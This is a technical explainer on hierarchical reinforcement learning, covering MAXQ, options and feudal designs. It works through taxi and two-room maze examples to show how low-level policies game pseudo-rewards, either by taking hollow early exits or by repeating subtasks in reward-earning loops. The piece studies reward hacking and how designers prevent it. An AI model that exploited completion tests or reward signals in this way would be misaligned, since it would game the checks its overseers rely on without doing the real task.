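# How low-level policies exploit rewards for completing subtasks by exiting early or repeatedly

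## Subtasks, exit conditions and pseudo-rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a large task into subtasks and learns a separate rule of behaviour for each. Every subtask needs a test that ends it, and designers often add a reward for passing that test so that the agent can master the subtask before it has ever finished the whole task. However, the agent may then learn to reach the rewarded end of a subtask without doing what the subtask was for, or it may complete the same subtask many times and never finish the whole task.

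### States, actions and rewards

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) introduced MAXQ, a method that splits a task into a hierarchy of subtasks and learns them together. Its running example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four named squares (Red, Green, Yellow and Blue) and wants to travel to one of them. The taxi has six actions: a move in each compass direction, Pickup and Putdown. Each action has a reward of −1, a delivery earns an additional 20, and an illegal Pickup or Putdown has a reward of −10. An episode, or one complete run of the task, ends when the passenger reaches the destination.

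A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the taxi task, it consists of the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's location (four named squares or inside the taxi) and the destination (four possibilities), which makes 500 states. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. A problem is a Markov decision process when the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

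The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over time. Often the sum is discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 on the tenth action adds about 7.7 to the return. The taxi task doesn't need discounting (γ = 1) because its episodes end.

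The value of a state under a given policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. In Dietterich's worked example, the taxi is one square from Red, where the passenger is waiting to go to Blue. The best policy takes one move, a Pickup, seven more moves and a Putdown. These ten actions lose 10 points and the delivery earns 20, so the value of the starting state is 10. The Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, a version for the Gymnasium software library, subtracts a point only on steps that trigger no other reward, so the same trip is worth 11. It also normally ends an episode after 200 steps.

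Many algorithms learn by estimating values. Q-learning, for example, estimates a value for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair just visited towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Information about a distant reward therefore has to travel backwards along the whole path that leads to it. This is slow on long paths, which is one of the main reasons for dividing a task into subtasks.

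### Options

The most common formal notion of a subtask is the option, from Sutton, Precup and Singh's *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option consists of a set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a stopping rule β that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example is opening a door. The policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. The option can start only in states where there is a door.

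An option runs like a subroutine. The parent, the higher level that decides which subtask to run, picks an option whose start set contains the current state. The option's own policy, called the low-level policy, then chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state s′. With probability β(s′), the option stops there and returns control to the parent; otherwise the low-level policy chooses another action. If the option runs for k steps, the parent discounts the value of the state where it stopped by γᵏ, so a slow option counts for less than a quick one with the same result.

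In the simplest kind of option, the stopping rule β depends only on the current state. Such an option cannot time out, because the state contains no record of how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow stopping rules that depend on everything that has happened since the option began. The designer can specify the stopping rule, or the agent can learn it.

The end of an episode also ends whatever option is running, and Sutton and colleagues build this in by setting β to 1 in the episode's final state. But an option can also stop in mid-episode, in which case later rewards still count towards the return for the whole task, and the parent may call the same option again if the start set permits. If the low-level policy learns from a reward of its own, however, the sum of that reward normally stops at the exit, and what happens afterwards affects its learning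 only through whatever number the designer has attached to the exit state.

Sutton and colleagues call that number a subgoal value. In their demonstration, the agent learns to walk from a room to a particular hallway. Reaching the target hallway is worth 1, and leaving by the other hallway is worth 0. There are no other rewards and γ is 0.9, so the low-level policy does best by reaching the target quickly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, calls this kind of signal an option reward and notes that others call it a pseudo-reward. Unlike the environment's reward, it is internal to the agent. A low-level policy can collect a lot of it while the agent earns nothing on the overall task.

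### The parts of a MAXQ subtask

MAXQ makes the pseudo-reward part of the definition of a subtask. For Dietterich a subtask Mᵢ is a triple ⟨Tᵢ, Aᵢ, R̃ᵢ⟩:

- Tᵢ, the termination predicate, is a yes-or-no test that divides all states into active ones, where the subtask can run, and terminal ones, where it stops. It is the subtask's exit condition, and the terminal states are its exit states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions that the subtask may use. They may be basic actions such as North, or other subtasks.
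- R̃ᵢ(s′ | s, a) is the pseudo-reward for a transition from an active state s, by action a, into an exit state s′. It expresses how desirable each exit state is for this subtask.

The taxi task breaks into four such pieces, arranged so that the higher ones call the lower ones.

| Subtask | Purpose | May call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Carry out the whole taxi task | Get, Put |
| Get | Drive to the passenger and pick the passenger up | Navigate, Pickup |
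| Put | Drive to the destination and set the passenger down | Navigate, Putdown |
| Navigate(t) | Move the taxi to the named square t | North, South, East, West |

A subtask can terminate in states that don't count as success. Dietterich's Put subtask, for example, terminates whenever the passenger is outside the taxi, whether at the destination or still waiting to be picked up. In practice, he therefore adds a goal predicate alongside the termination predicate to identify which exit states count as success. Exits that satisfy the goal predicate get a pseudo-reward of 0, and all others get a fixed penalty, such as −100, large enough that a successful exit is always better than an unsuccessful one.

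The goal predicate is one form of completion test, which decides whether an exit earns the reward for success. In MAXQ the programmer writes this test by hand; other systems may use a learned detector. The test and the rewards attached to it are the only information the low-level policy gets about what the designer intended. A mistake in the exit condition makes a subtask stop at the wrong time, but a mistake in the completion test is worse in one respect, because it trains the policy to seek the wrong exits.

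MAXQ also specifies which level counts which reward. It splits the value of calling a child subtask a from subtask i in state s into two terms:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward while the child a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected reward for finishing subtask i after the child has stopped. On the trip from Red to Blue, the first move north earns −1 and completes Navigate, so the completion term for Navigate is 0. Get still needs a Pickup, which adds −1. Root then has eight actions left, at −1 each, and a delivery worth 20, which together add −8 + 20 = 12. The sum is −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10, the same value as before.

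Pseudo-rewards would distort these sums if the parent task counted them, since the parent would then be solving a different problem from the original. Dietterich's learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, avoids this by keeping two completion functions for each subtask. One includes the pseudo-reward and is used only inside the subtask, to find its best policy. The other excludes the pseudo-reward, and parent tasks use it to calculate the value of calling the subtask. Some hierarchical systems do not keep the two separate.

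### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

A hierarchy restricts what the agent can do, so it may rule out the best policy for the original task. Dietterich shows this with a "fickle" taxi passenger, who may choose a new destination just after the taxi has driven off. Under strict hierarchical execution, a Navigate subtask already under way must reach the old destination before the taxi can do anything else, whereas an unrestricted policy would turn round at once.

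The next best thing is a hierarchically optimal policy, which earns the highest return for the whole task among all the policies that the hierarchy allows. Such a policy may require a subtask to do something that looks wasteful when the subtask is judged alone, such as taking a longer way out of a room because the farther door is nearer to the final goal.

MAXQ uses a weaker standard, recursive optimality, in which each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards (the environment's rewards while it runs, plus its pseudo-reward), given the policies of the subtasks below it. This standard does not depend on what the parent task needs. Dietterich proves that MAXQ-Q converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates. The proof applies to the pseudo-rewards as written, so if they favour a useless exit, the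 algorithm will converge to a policy that takes it.

Designers accept the weaker standard because it lets the agent solve each subtask without regard to the task that called it. Get and Put can share one Navigate policy, which can ignore the passenger. Without such simplifications, the MAXQ tables for the taxi task hold 14,000 entries, more than four times the 3,000 that ordinary Q-learning needs. Dropping irrelevant information cuts the Navigate tables from 8,000 entries to 400, and similar reductions elsewhere bring the total down to 632.

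A hierarchically optimal method generally has to give up reusable subtasks. If the best way to leave a room depends on where the final goal is, the policy for leaving the room must take the goal's location into account, so it doesn't transfer to a task with another goal. Dietterich argues for reusable subtasks, while granting that recursively optimal policies may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones. In his method, the programmer must also guess how good each exit state is for the larger task, which is hard before anyone has solved that task.

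### Paying for obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993), an earlier design, deliberately separates the levels even more sharply. It arranges learners in a chain of managers and sub-managers. In the maze experiment, each manager was responsible for a region and could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area.

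Under their rule of "reward hiding", a manager must reward a sub-manager for carrying out an order, whether or not the order was good. The sub-manager is rewarded for reaching its assigned sub-goal even if this does nothing for the manager's own goal, and it gets no reward for missing the sub-goal even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's goal.

The rule lets the lower levels become competent before the agent has ever reached the final goal and while the managers are still giving poor orders. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first but later learned much faster, although Dayan and Hinton caution that they made little effort to tune either system. They updated a manager's estimates only when the levels below had carried out its order, so that the manager would not learn from results the order had not produced.

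Rewarding a low-level policy for work that doesn't help the larger task is therefore sometimes intended. If a sub-manager carries out a pointless instruction, it has done what the subtask was for, and the fault lies with the level that gave the instruction. It is a different problem when the policy earns the reward without carrying out the instruction.

### Early exit and repeated exit

An early exit occurs when a low-level policy reaches a rewarded exit state without achieving the subtask's purpose. "Early" refers to this unfinished purpose, but such an exit usually also takes fewer steps, which is often why the policy favors it.

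In an invented variant of the taxi task, the designer wants Navigate(Blue) to bring the taxi to Blue but mistakenly writes the exit condition as "the taxi is on a named square", with a pseudo-reward of 10 for every exit. The passenger is at Blue, and the taxi starts at the left end of the middle row, five moves from Blue and two moves from both Red and Yellow. Each move earns −1, so driving to Blue earns 10 − 5 = 5, while stopping at Red or Yellow earns 10 − 2 = 8. The best policy for the subtask therefore stops at Red or Yellow, and control returns to Get with the passenger still at Blue. Get cannot call Navigate again because the taxi is already in one of Navigate's exit states. The only action left is Pickup, which is illegal there and earns −10 each time.

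A repeated exit occurs when the system keeps completing the same subtask, or cycle of subtasks, without advancing the whole task. Each completion may be genuine. The repetition is possible only because the episode continues after a subtask ends.

In a second invented variant, Get has a correct exit condition and a pseudo-reward of 10 for each pickup, which the designer also adds to the return for the whole task. Root may call Putdown directly, and the taxi may set the passenger down at any named square. Taxi and passenger are both at Red, and the destination is Blue. Picking the passenger up and delivering them to Blue takes nine actions and earns 10 + 20 − 9 = 21, but it ends the episode, so the taxi can collect no more bonuses. Picking the passenger up and setting them down again at Red takes two actions and earns 10 − 2 = 8. Three such rounds earn 24, more than the delivery, and a limit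 of 200 steps allows 100 rounds, worth 800 points.

MAXQ-Q's separate completion functions would remove this incentive, because each round would then count as a loss of 2 points at Root. They do not rule out every loop, though. In a two-room maze that Dietterich describes, a natural-looking goal predicate is enough to make a robot go back and forth between the rooms for ever.

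## What theory says about leaving a subtask too early

The best policy for a subtask depends on how much each exit pays and how far away it is. Suppose that the pseudo-reward is the only reward inside the subtask and that every move succeeds. An exit that pays R and lies d steps away is then worth γᵈR at the start. (The earlier formula for the return leaves the first reward undiscounted. Following it here would divide every figure by γ and change none of the comparisons.)

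Let the true completion pay Rₜ and lie n steps away. A hollow exit, meaning a state that passes the completion test although the subtask has not served its purpose, pays Rₕ and lies m steps away. The best policy takes the hollow exit whenever

γᵐRₕ > γⁿRₜ

When a policy gets the same reward for exiting a subtask early as for completing it, exiting early is worth more under any discount factor below 1. For example, suppose both give a reward of 1, completion is 10 steps away and the early exit is 2 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.95, completing the subtask is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and exiting early is worth 0.95², or about 0.90, so the policy leaves after two steps.

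For a given discount factor, how much more reward true completion needs than the early exit depends only on the eight steps between them. With a discount factor of 0.95, the policy will prefer true completion only if its reward is more than 1/0.95⁸, or about 1.51, times the reward for the early exit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ratio only has to exceed about 1.08. But a designer can reward the two exits differently only if the completion test distinguishes them.

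Some tests can tell the hollow state from true completion most of the time. Suppose the test accepts the hollow state with probability q and always accepts true completion, and the policy has a single attempt, so a rejected exit ends the subtask with no reward. The hollow exit is then worth 0.95² × q on average, which is more than true completion is worth once q exceeds 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. If the test also rejects a tenth of true completions, the threshold falls to about 0.60. If the policy can wait in the hollow state and try again at every step, with an independent chance each time, the threshold falls to about 0.09.

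The probability q applies to a single state, so a detector's average accuracy is a poor guide to it. A detector that classifies 99% of ordinary states correctly may still accept one nearby hollow state almost every time, and training rewards the policy for finding that state.

### Two doors out of a room

A policy can also favor a nearby exit when the completion test is always correct. In Dietterich's two-room maze, a robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room through one of two doors. Each move earns a reward of −1, with no discounting. The subtask Exit ends when the robot leaves the left room, and both doors give a pseudo-reward of 0, so the subtask's best policy always takes the nearest door.

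Leaving by either door completes the Exit subtask. But the goal is two moves beyond the upper door and six beyond the lower one, so the exit states are really worth −2 and −6. A robot two moves from the lower door and three from the upper would leave by the lower one and reach the goal in eight moves instead of five.

Dietterich points out that replacing the two zeros with −2 and −6 restores the best policy. The policy then chooses the lower door only from squares more than four moves closer to it than to the upper door, which are exactly the squares from which the lower door is the faster way to the goal. He adds that earlier researchers had missed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one exit state, which left no choice of exit.

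The right pseudo-reward for an exit is therefore the value of everything that follows it. In this maze, counting the moves gives this value. In a larger task, it is hard to guess because it depends on how well the agent will perform all the later subtasks. It also changes whenever the goal moves. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a MAXQ designer can deal with this by making only the relevant facts, such as the final destination, parameters of the subtask. The agent then has to learn a separate policy for each destination.

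More recent theory still treats the exit value as a design choice. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives every subtask an explicit exit reward. For options, this reward can be the parent's value for the exit state, and for subtasks of reaching a given goal, it can be zero. In the paper's two-level learner, an option's exit reward is the parent's current estimate of the value of the best option available in the exit state, which the agent updates as it learns.

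A subtask policy can also be almost perfect by its own standard while the overall policy is far from the best. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) rule this out by assumption so they can prove that their algorithm can learn both levels at once. Under one of their conditions, a policy that always ends a subtask somewhere different from the best policy must lose at least one full point of local reward. Two equally distant doors with the same pseudo-reward violate this condition, because a policy can switch doors without losing any local reward. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is relative to the local rewards as written, and a subtask can meet the condition while clearly favouring an exit that doesn't help the overall task.

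### Estimating what an exit is worth

Exit values do not have to be exact. Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, a paper first presented in 1998, divide the states into regions and treat each local policy as a single action of the parent. Each local policy counts the environment's rewards inside its region plus an assumed value for the exit it takes. If every assumed value is within ε of the true one, the overall policy loses at most

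2εγ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, the bound is 38ε. It is this large because the same error can recur every time the agent crosses a region. If every local policy runs for at least ten steps, the bound drops to about 3ε.

One way to get good exit values is to start with guesses and correct them. *Decomposition Techniques for Planning in Stochastic Domains* (Dean and Lin, 1995) describes a method that solves each local problem with guessed exit values, calculates what the exits are worth under the resulting policies, then solves the problems again with the new values. In the two-room maze, one correction is enough. The first round sets both exit values to 0 and sends the robot to the nearest door, but it also finds the shortest paths in the right room, which give the values −2 and −6. Where regions lead back into one another, each region's exit values depend on the other regions' policies, and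 the process may need many rounds.

Dean and Lin proved that their estimates converge to an optimal solution. But Dietterich observes that the agent must solve the whole hierarchy repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy. The finished policies also suit only one set of exit values, so a new goal may require another series of rounds.

*Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems* (Parr, 2013; first presented in 1998) avoids guessing the exit values by preparing for every possible set of them. Its main algorithm builds a cache of policies for a region, starting with the best policy for the lowest possible exit values. It then uses linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) to find the exit values for which the current cache does worst, and adds the best policy for those values. It stops when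 the worst error is below a chosen tolerance. The parent later picks whichever cached policy suits the actual task.

Parr tried this on a room with 25 squares and two exits, where 20% of moves went in an unintended direction and exit values could range from 0 to 20. An evenly spaced grid over that range would have needed 4 million policies at a tolerance of 0.01 and 400 million at a tolerance ten times finer. The search produced the same 22 policies at both tolerances. Two policies, one per exit, would not have been enough because moves were unreliable. When one exit is much more valuable than the other, the best route to it stays close to the walls, so that the agent is less likely to leave through the wrong exit by accident.

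Such a cache also handles hollow exits, as long as the state description distinguishes them from real completions. Because a hollow exit leads to little reward, the parent would choose a policy that avoids it. Building the cache may need a separate linear program for every combination of entry point, state, action and stored policy, and Dietterich calls the method quite inefficient. However, the designer builds the cache only once and can reuse it in any problem that contains the same room. Parr's approach works best when regions share few exits, and he had no proof that the cache would always stay small.

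Hauskrecht and colleagues tested a set of policies that takes less computation to prepare. For each exit, they computed one policy with a high value on that exit and low values on all the others, and they added one policy that stays in the region. In three mazes with 36, 66 and 121 states, preparing these policies saved computation overall after 22 to 24 tasks with different goals. The resulting routes were on average about 1%, 14% and 8% worse than those found by solving the full problem. One weakness is that each policy aims only for its own exit. If two exits are equally good and the agent slips towards the one its policy does not target, it turns back when it should leave.

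*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) describes a later, related design. Each room has one low-level policy per exit direction, and a planner chooses the direction whenever the agent enters a room, so the choice of door can take the rest of the route into account. How much computation this kind of division saves depends heavily on how the problem is divided. In their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011, first published in 1999), Boutilier, Dean and Hanks found that such divisions had brought little computational benefit by 1999, except where people had supplied good regions and local policies by hand.

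Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, have the parent supply the exit values while the agent is acting. They add a third term to the two in MAXQ:

Q = V + C + E

V is the expected reward from the child, C is the expected reward from the rest of the current subtask, and E is the expected reward after the current subtask ends. MAXQ leaves out E. Learning E directly can take a lot of experience, since it may depend on almost anything in the task.

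Their solution is to calculate E from a function that the parent passes down when it calls a subtask. This function gives the value of each possible exit state. For each of its choices, the subtask averages these values, weighted by the probability of reaching each exit state. The parent's function already includes what it received from its own parent, so the calculation covers the whole hierarchy. The agent has to learn the exit probabilities instead of E.

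This is easy when a subtask has only one possible exit state. For a taxi navigating to a fixed square, E is the same for every route, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the state also includes the taxi's fuel level, different routes leave different amounts of fuel, and E matters. In general, E only needs to account for variables that the subtask affects and that the parent task's value depends on. A taxi driver who owns shares can ignore the stock market when choosing a route, because the route doesn't affect it. But Marthi and colleagues found no exact way to represent the exit probabilities compactly in a version with dangerous cliffs and traffic that changed at every step.

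They also compared learners in a six-by-six taxi world with two passengers and 15,552 states. The learner that ignored exit values learned a slightly worse policy. It too readily served generous passengers travelling to remote places, because it counted the fare towards the subtask but not the taxi's poor position afterwards.

Rewarding exits by their actual value to the parent task removes the extra reward for exits that make no real progress, but it makes subtasks harder to reuse and relies on the parent's value estimates being accurate. Before the agent has ever finished the whole task, those estimates may be the same for every exit, in which case the low-level policy will again favor the nearest one.

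Exact exit values can also make a subtask redundant. If a subtask uses them and counts all the main task's rewards, it is simply the main task again, and *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) argues that solving it would probably add nothing new. The paper therefore sets the value of stopping to the estimated value of the state plus a bonus for a chosen feature, such as being in a doorway. The bonus overvalues some exits, but if the estimates are accurate and bonuses are never negative, the policy can give up no more of the main task's return than the largest bonus. Otherwise it would do better on the subtask by following the main task's best policy.

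In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a field between the start and a doorway subtracts 1 point for each step taken in it. An option trained only to find the shortest path goes straight through the field, while one trained on a subtask that keeps the task's own rewards goes around it. When they gave each option to a planning program, the option that goes around the field made planning much faster, but the shortest-path option made it slower than having no option at all.

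### Zero for success, −100 for failure

Dietterich concluded that in practice the programmer has to choose the pseudo-rewards. His rule of 0 for success and a fixed penalty for failure worked very well on the problems he tried. The rule does not require knowing the true exit values, but it assumes the penalty is large enough.

At −1 per step without discounting, a successful exit n steps away is worth −n, and a failed exit m steps away is worth −100 − m. The policy therefore prefers failure when the goal is more than 100 steps farther away than the failed exit (n − m > 100). No trip on the five-by-five taxi grid comes close to this, but it could easily happen in a large building. At −5 per step, the difference only has to exceed 20 steps. A larger penalty for failure raises this threshold, but keeping it finite can be useful because it lets the policy give up when the goal has become unreachable,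 instead of wandering forever.

Discounting changes the calculation by limiting the total step penalty. With γ = 0.95, even an endless walk at −1 per step loses 20 points, so any route to the goal, however long, is better than a −100 exit. With γ = 0.999, an endless walk loses 1,000 points, and the −100 exit gives the higher return once the goal is about 105 steps farther away than the exit.

The penalty also helps when the test is unreliable. In the earlier example, the hollow exit takes 2 steps and true completion takes 10. Now let each step give −1, without discounting, and let the test accept the hollow state with probability q and otherwise impose the −100 penalty. The hollow exit then returns −2 − 100(1 − q) on average, compared with −10 for true completion, so its average return is higher only if q is above 0.92. With a penalty of −1,000, that threshold rises to 0.992.

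If the goal predicate always accepts the hollow state, a penalty has no effect. Both exits then have a pseudo-reward of 0, and the hollow one scores higher, at −2 compared with −10. In the earlier Navigate(Blue) example, even a penalty of a million points would not send the taxi on to Blue, because the test counts a stop at Red or Yellow as a success. Dietterich found it easy to make mistakes in writing these predicates, and he warned that such mistakes are hard to avoid in more complex domains.

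## What theory says about completing a subtask again and again

A system that keeps completing subtasks without finishing the task may have one of three faults. Its exit conditions may cause it to loop even though looping earns no reward. The parent may be counting pseudo-rewards when it decides which subtask to call. Or a low-level learner may be adding up pseudo-rewards from many successive subtasks, because its value estimates include rewards received after the current subtask exits. These faults can produce the same behaviour, but fixing one often does not fix the others.

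### Loops that earn nothing

Dietterich's example of a badly written predicate uses the two-room maze again. The original robot could move only north, south and east, so it could never go back to the left room. Dietterich adds a West action. He also defines the subtask for the right room as successful if the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. This is a natural definition, since any exit from the left room also counts as success in that room's subtask.

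The best policy for the right room now heads for the nearest of the goal, the upper door and the lower door. A robot that has just come in through the upper door is two moves from the goal but only one move from the left room, so it goes back. In the left room, the nearest way out is the door it has just used, so it steps back and forth through that door for ever. It reaches the goal only if it starts in one of the few squares closer to the goal than to either door.

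Each subtask's policy is optimal for that subtask. Every exit has a pseudo-reward of 0 and every move has a reward of −1, so the robot's total reward falls by 2 per round. The parent can't break the loop because it has only one subtask to call in each room. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever has a value of −100 for a robot just inside the upper door, while walking to the goal has a value of −1.99. Dietterich's convergence proof covers the discounted case, and it guarantees that the algorithm will learn the loop because the loop is recursively optimal.

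Dietterich calls such mistakes "undesired termination" bugs. He fixes this by narrowing the goal predicate for the right room so that only reaching the goal satisfies it. Leaving by a door still ends the subtask, but it now counts as a failure with a penalty such as −100, so the robot makes the two moves to the goal.

Exploration can hide this kind of bug during training. One random step towards the goal is enough to get the robot out of the loop, because the goal is then one move away and the left room is two moves away. The loop may therefore appear only when the designer switches exploration off. Removing pseudo-rewards would not fix the bug, since they are already zero.

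### Pseudo-reward in the parent's values

Some loops do earn points, as in the invented taxi variant where Root may set the passenger down at any named square. Each round of Pickup and Putdown was worth 8 points there because Root counted the 10-point pickup bonus. Dietterich calls this contamination because the pseudo-rewards spread into all the completion functions in the hierarchy.

MAXQ-Q prevents this with its two completion functions. Suppose subtask i has called child a in state s, and the child has run for N steps and stopped in state s′. The algorithm first finds the best child to call next, a\*, which is the one with the highest C̃(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′). It then makes two updates with learning rate α:

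C̃(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C̃(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [R̃ᵢ(s′) + C̃(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′)]

C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ [C(i, s′, a\*) + V(a\*, s′)]

The subtask chooses its actions using C̃, which includes its pseudo-reward R̃ᵢ, while the parent uses C. If s′ is an exit state, nothing more happens inside the subtask, so the last two terms in each bracket are zero.

Both updates use the same a\*, even where a different child has the highest plain value. C therefore measures what the subtask's actual policy earns on the real task, including any losses that the pseudo-reward causes. V, the value of a child, never includes the child's pseudo-reward, so a pseudo-reward affects choices inside its own subtask but cannot inflate the value that the parent uses for that subtask.

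In the taxi variant, suppose the taxi and passenger are both at Red, all completion values start at 0 and α is 0.5. The first Pickup raises C̃ for Get to 5, the second raises it to 7.5, and it approaches 10 as Get repeats the action. C stays at 0. Pickup gives a reward of −1, so its value inside Get approaches 9, while calling Get is worth −1 to Root. A round of Pickup and Putdown therefore gives Root a total reward of −2, whereas picking the passenger up and driving to Blue gives it 20 − 9 = 11.

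*Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) applies the same rule to a class of problems in which a change of variables makes the value equations linear.

Keeping the values separate lets the parent estimate the value of a bad subtask accurately, but it does not improve the subtask. If Navigate(Blue) stops at Red, its parent can learn that the call is worth little and choose an alternative, provided the hierarchy offers one, but Navigate will keep stopping at Red.

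### Value estimates that cross exits

Separate values at the parent are also not enough if the low-level policy itself benefits from the next subtask's pseudo-reward. In another invented taxi variant, a single neural network runs both Get and Put. It receives a bonus of 10 for each pickup and each delivery, with no penalty for a failed exit. As before, the taxi may set the passenger down at any named square. The taxi is at Red with the passenger on board, and the destination is Blue.

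Driving to Blue and delivering the passenger takes eight actions and earns 10 + 20 − 8 = 22. Setting the passenger down at Red loses a point and ends Put in failure. The parent then calls Get, and the pickup earns 10 − 1 = 9. This round earns 8 points in total, and the delivery is still available. The fault is in the policy for Put, which ends in failure because failure leads to another bonus. The parent is right to call Get, since a passenger standing at Red does need picking up.

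The network can learn this only if its value estimate for Put includes rewards from the next Get. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, distinguishes two kinds of estimate. A segment value ends when the agent finishes its current goal, while a continual value also includes what the agent can earn from later goals. Let d be 1 if the current step finishes the goal and 0 otherwise. The numbers towards which the two estimates move are then:

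Segment: r + (1 − d) V(z′, g)

Continual: r + γ[(1 − d) W(z′, g) + d H(z′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, g is the current goal, z′ is the agent's next internal state, and H(z′) is the value of the best goal to pursue from there. V is the segment value, and W is the continual value. With the segment target, setting the passenger down at Red is worth −1, so the taxi drives to Blue. With the continual target, H(z′) includes the bonus for the next pickup and every later bonus.

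A program's estimate can continue past the end of a subtask without anyone intending it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes the usual way to stop it, which is a termination function, often called "dones" in code, that sets rewards to zero once the agent has reached its goal. This function has to depend on the current goal. If the program marks only the end of the episode as "done", the estimate continues through every subtask. In one of Murphy's learning rules, the low-level estimate uses whatever goal is active at the next step, so it passes from one goal to another without any special code. This is harmless there because the rule counts only the environment's reward.

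Ending the estimate at the exit prevents the loop, but it also has a drawback. Murphy gives the example of two actions that finish the current goal with the same immediate reward, where one leaves the agent near many valuable goals and the other leaves it trapped. The two actions may have equal segment values, even though the first has a higher continual value. As in the two-door problem, this makes the nearest door look as good as the best one.

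A designer can avoid both problems by letting the value estimate continue past a subtask's exit but counting only the task's own reward after that point. The exit term E of Marthi and colleagues has this form when it contains no pseudo-reward. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) trains the low-level policy on an internal reward but includes only the task's reward in the value estimates for subgoals. The high-level policy picks a new subgoal at fixed intervals, and each estimate depends on the number of steps left in the interval. For example, the estimate for six remaining steps builds on the one for five, and the estimate for the last step builds on the value of the next subgoal.

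Liu and Jing tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk and move an object. It succeeded in 32.8% of trials, compared with 9.6% for their version of HIRO, an earlier hierarchical method. On a second task the success rates were 14% and 0%, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The experiments are evidence that an agent can learn such estimates and benefit from them, though they were not about repeated exits.

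### When another round pays

Suppose that an estimate does add up pseudo-rewards across exits. A subtask takes 4 steps and pays 1 each time, and the agent can start it again at once. The discount factor is 0.99, and the first payment comes at step 4. Repeating the subtask for ever is worth

0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.4

The agent could also complete the subtask once, at step 4, and finish the whole task at step 10 for a reward of 20, twenty times the bonus. This is worth 0.99⁴ + 20 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 19.0, which is less than repeating the subtask is worth, so the agent never finishes.

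Comparing the gain and loss from a single extra round gives the same answer. The second subtask reward arrives at step 8 and adds 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. The extra round also delays the final reward by four steps, which lowers its discounted value by about 0.71. The round is therefore worth taking, and the agent faces the same choice when it ends.

The result depends heavily on the discount factor:

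| Discount factor | Repeat for ever | Complete once, then finish | Final reward above which finishing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.99 | 24.4 | 19.0 | 25.9 |
| 0.999 | 249.4 | 20.8 | 250.9 |

Raising the discount factor to discourage early exits may cause the agent to repeat a subtask endlessly. In the case of early exits, raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 made a nearby hollow exit less attractive. Here, the same change keeps the agent from ever finishing a task that it would otherwise finish.

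A step limit caps the total reward but may not remove the incentive to repeat the subtask. With no discounting and a limit of 200 steps, repeating the subtask until the end earns 50. An agent that can see how much time is left does better by completing the subtask 48 times and then finishing the task at step 198, for a total of 68. This agent finishes the task in every episode, so a designer who checked only the success rate would not notice the problem.

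*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) defines a loop as any stretch of behaviour that begins and ends in the same state. If a task has no discounting and no step limit, and some loop has a positive total reward, an optimal policy will never end the episode, because it can collect infinite reward. In the taxi variant where Root's reward includes the bonus, a loop takes two actions at −1 each, so any pickup bonus above 2 makes its total reward positive.

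Dietterich's rule, which gives a pseudo-reward of 0 for success and a penalty for failure, passes this test even when pseudo-rewards are counted in the parent's values, because repeated successful exits add nothing. Murphy's internal reward similarly gives a correct finish only the environment's reward and a false one the lowest reward possible. Neither rule prevents looping if the environment itself rewards the loop. Potential-based shaping permits positive bonuses but offsets them elsewhere in the loop, and a termination cost reduces the net reward from each round.

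Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a relatively small bonus can be enough. In their three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching a halfway state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay indefinitely or move to the goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on.

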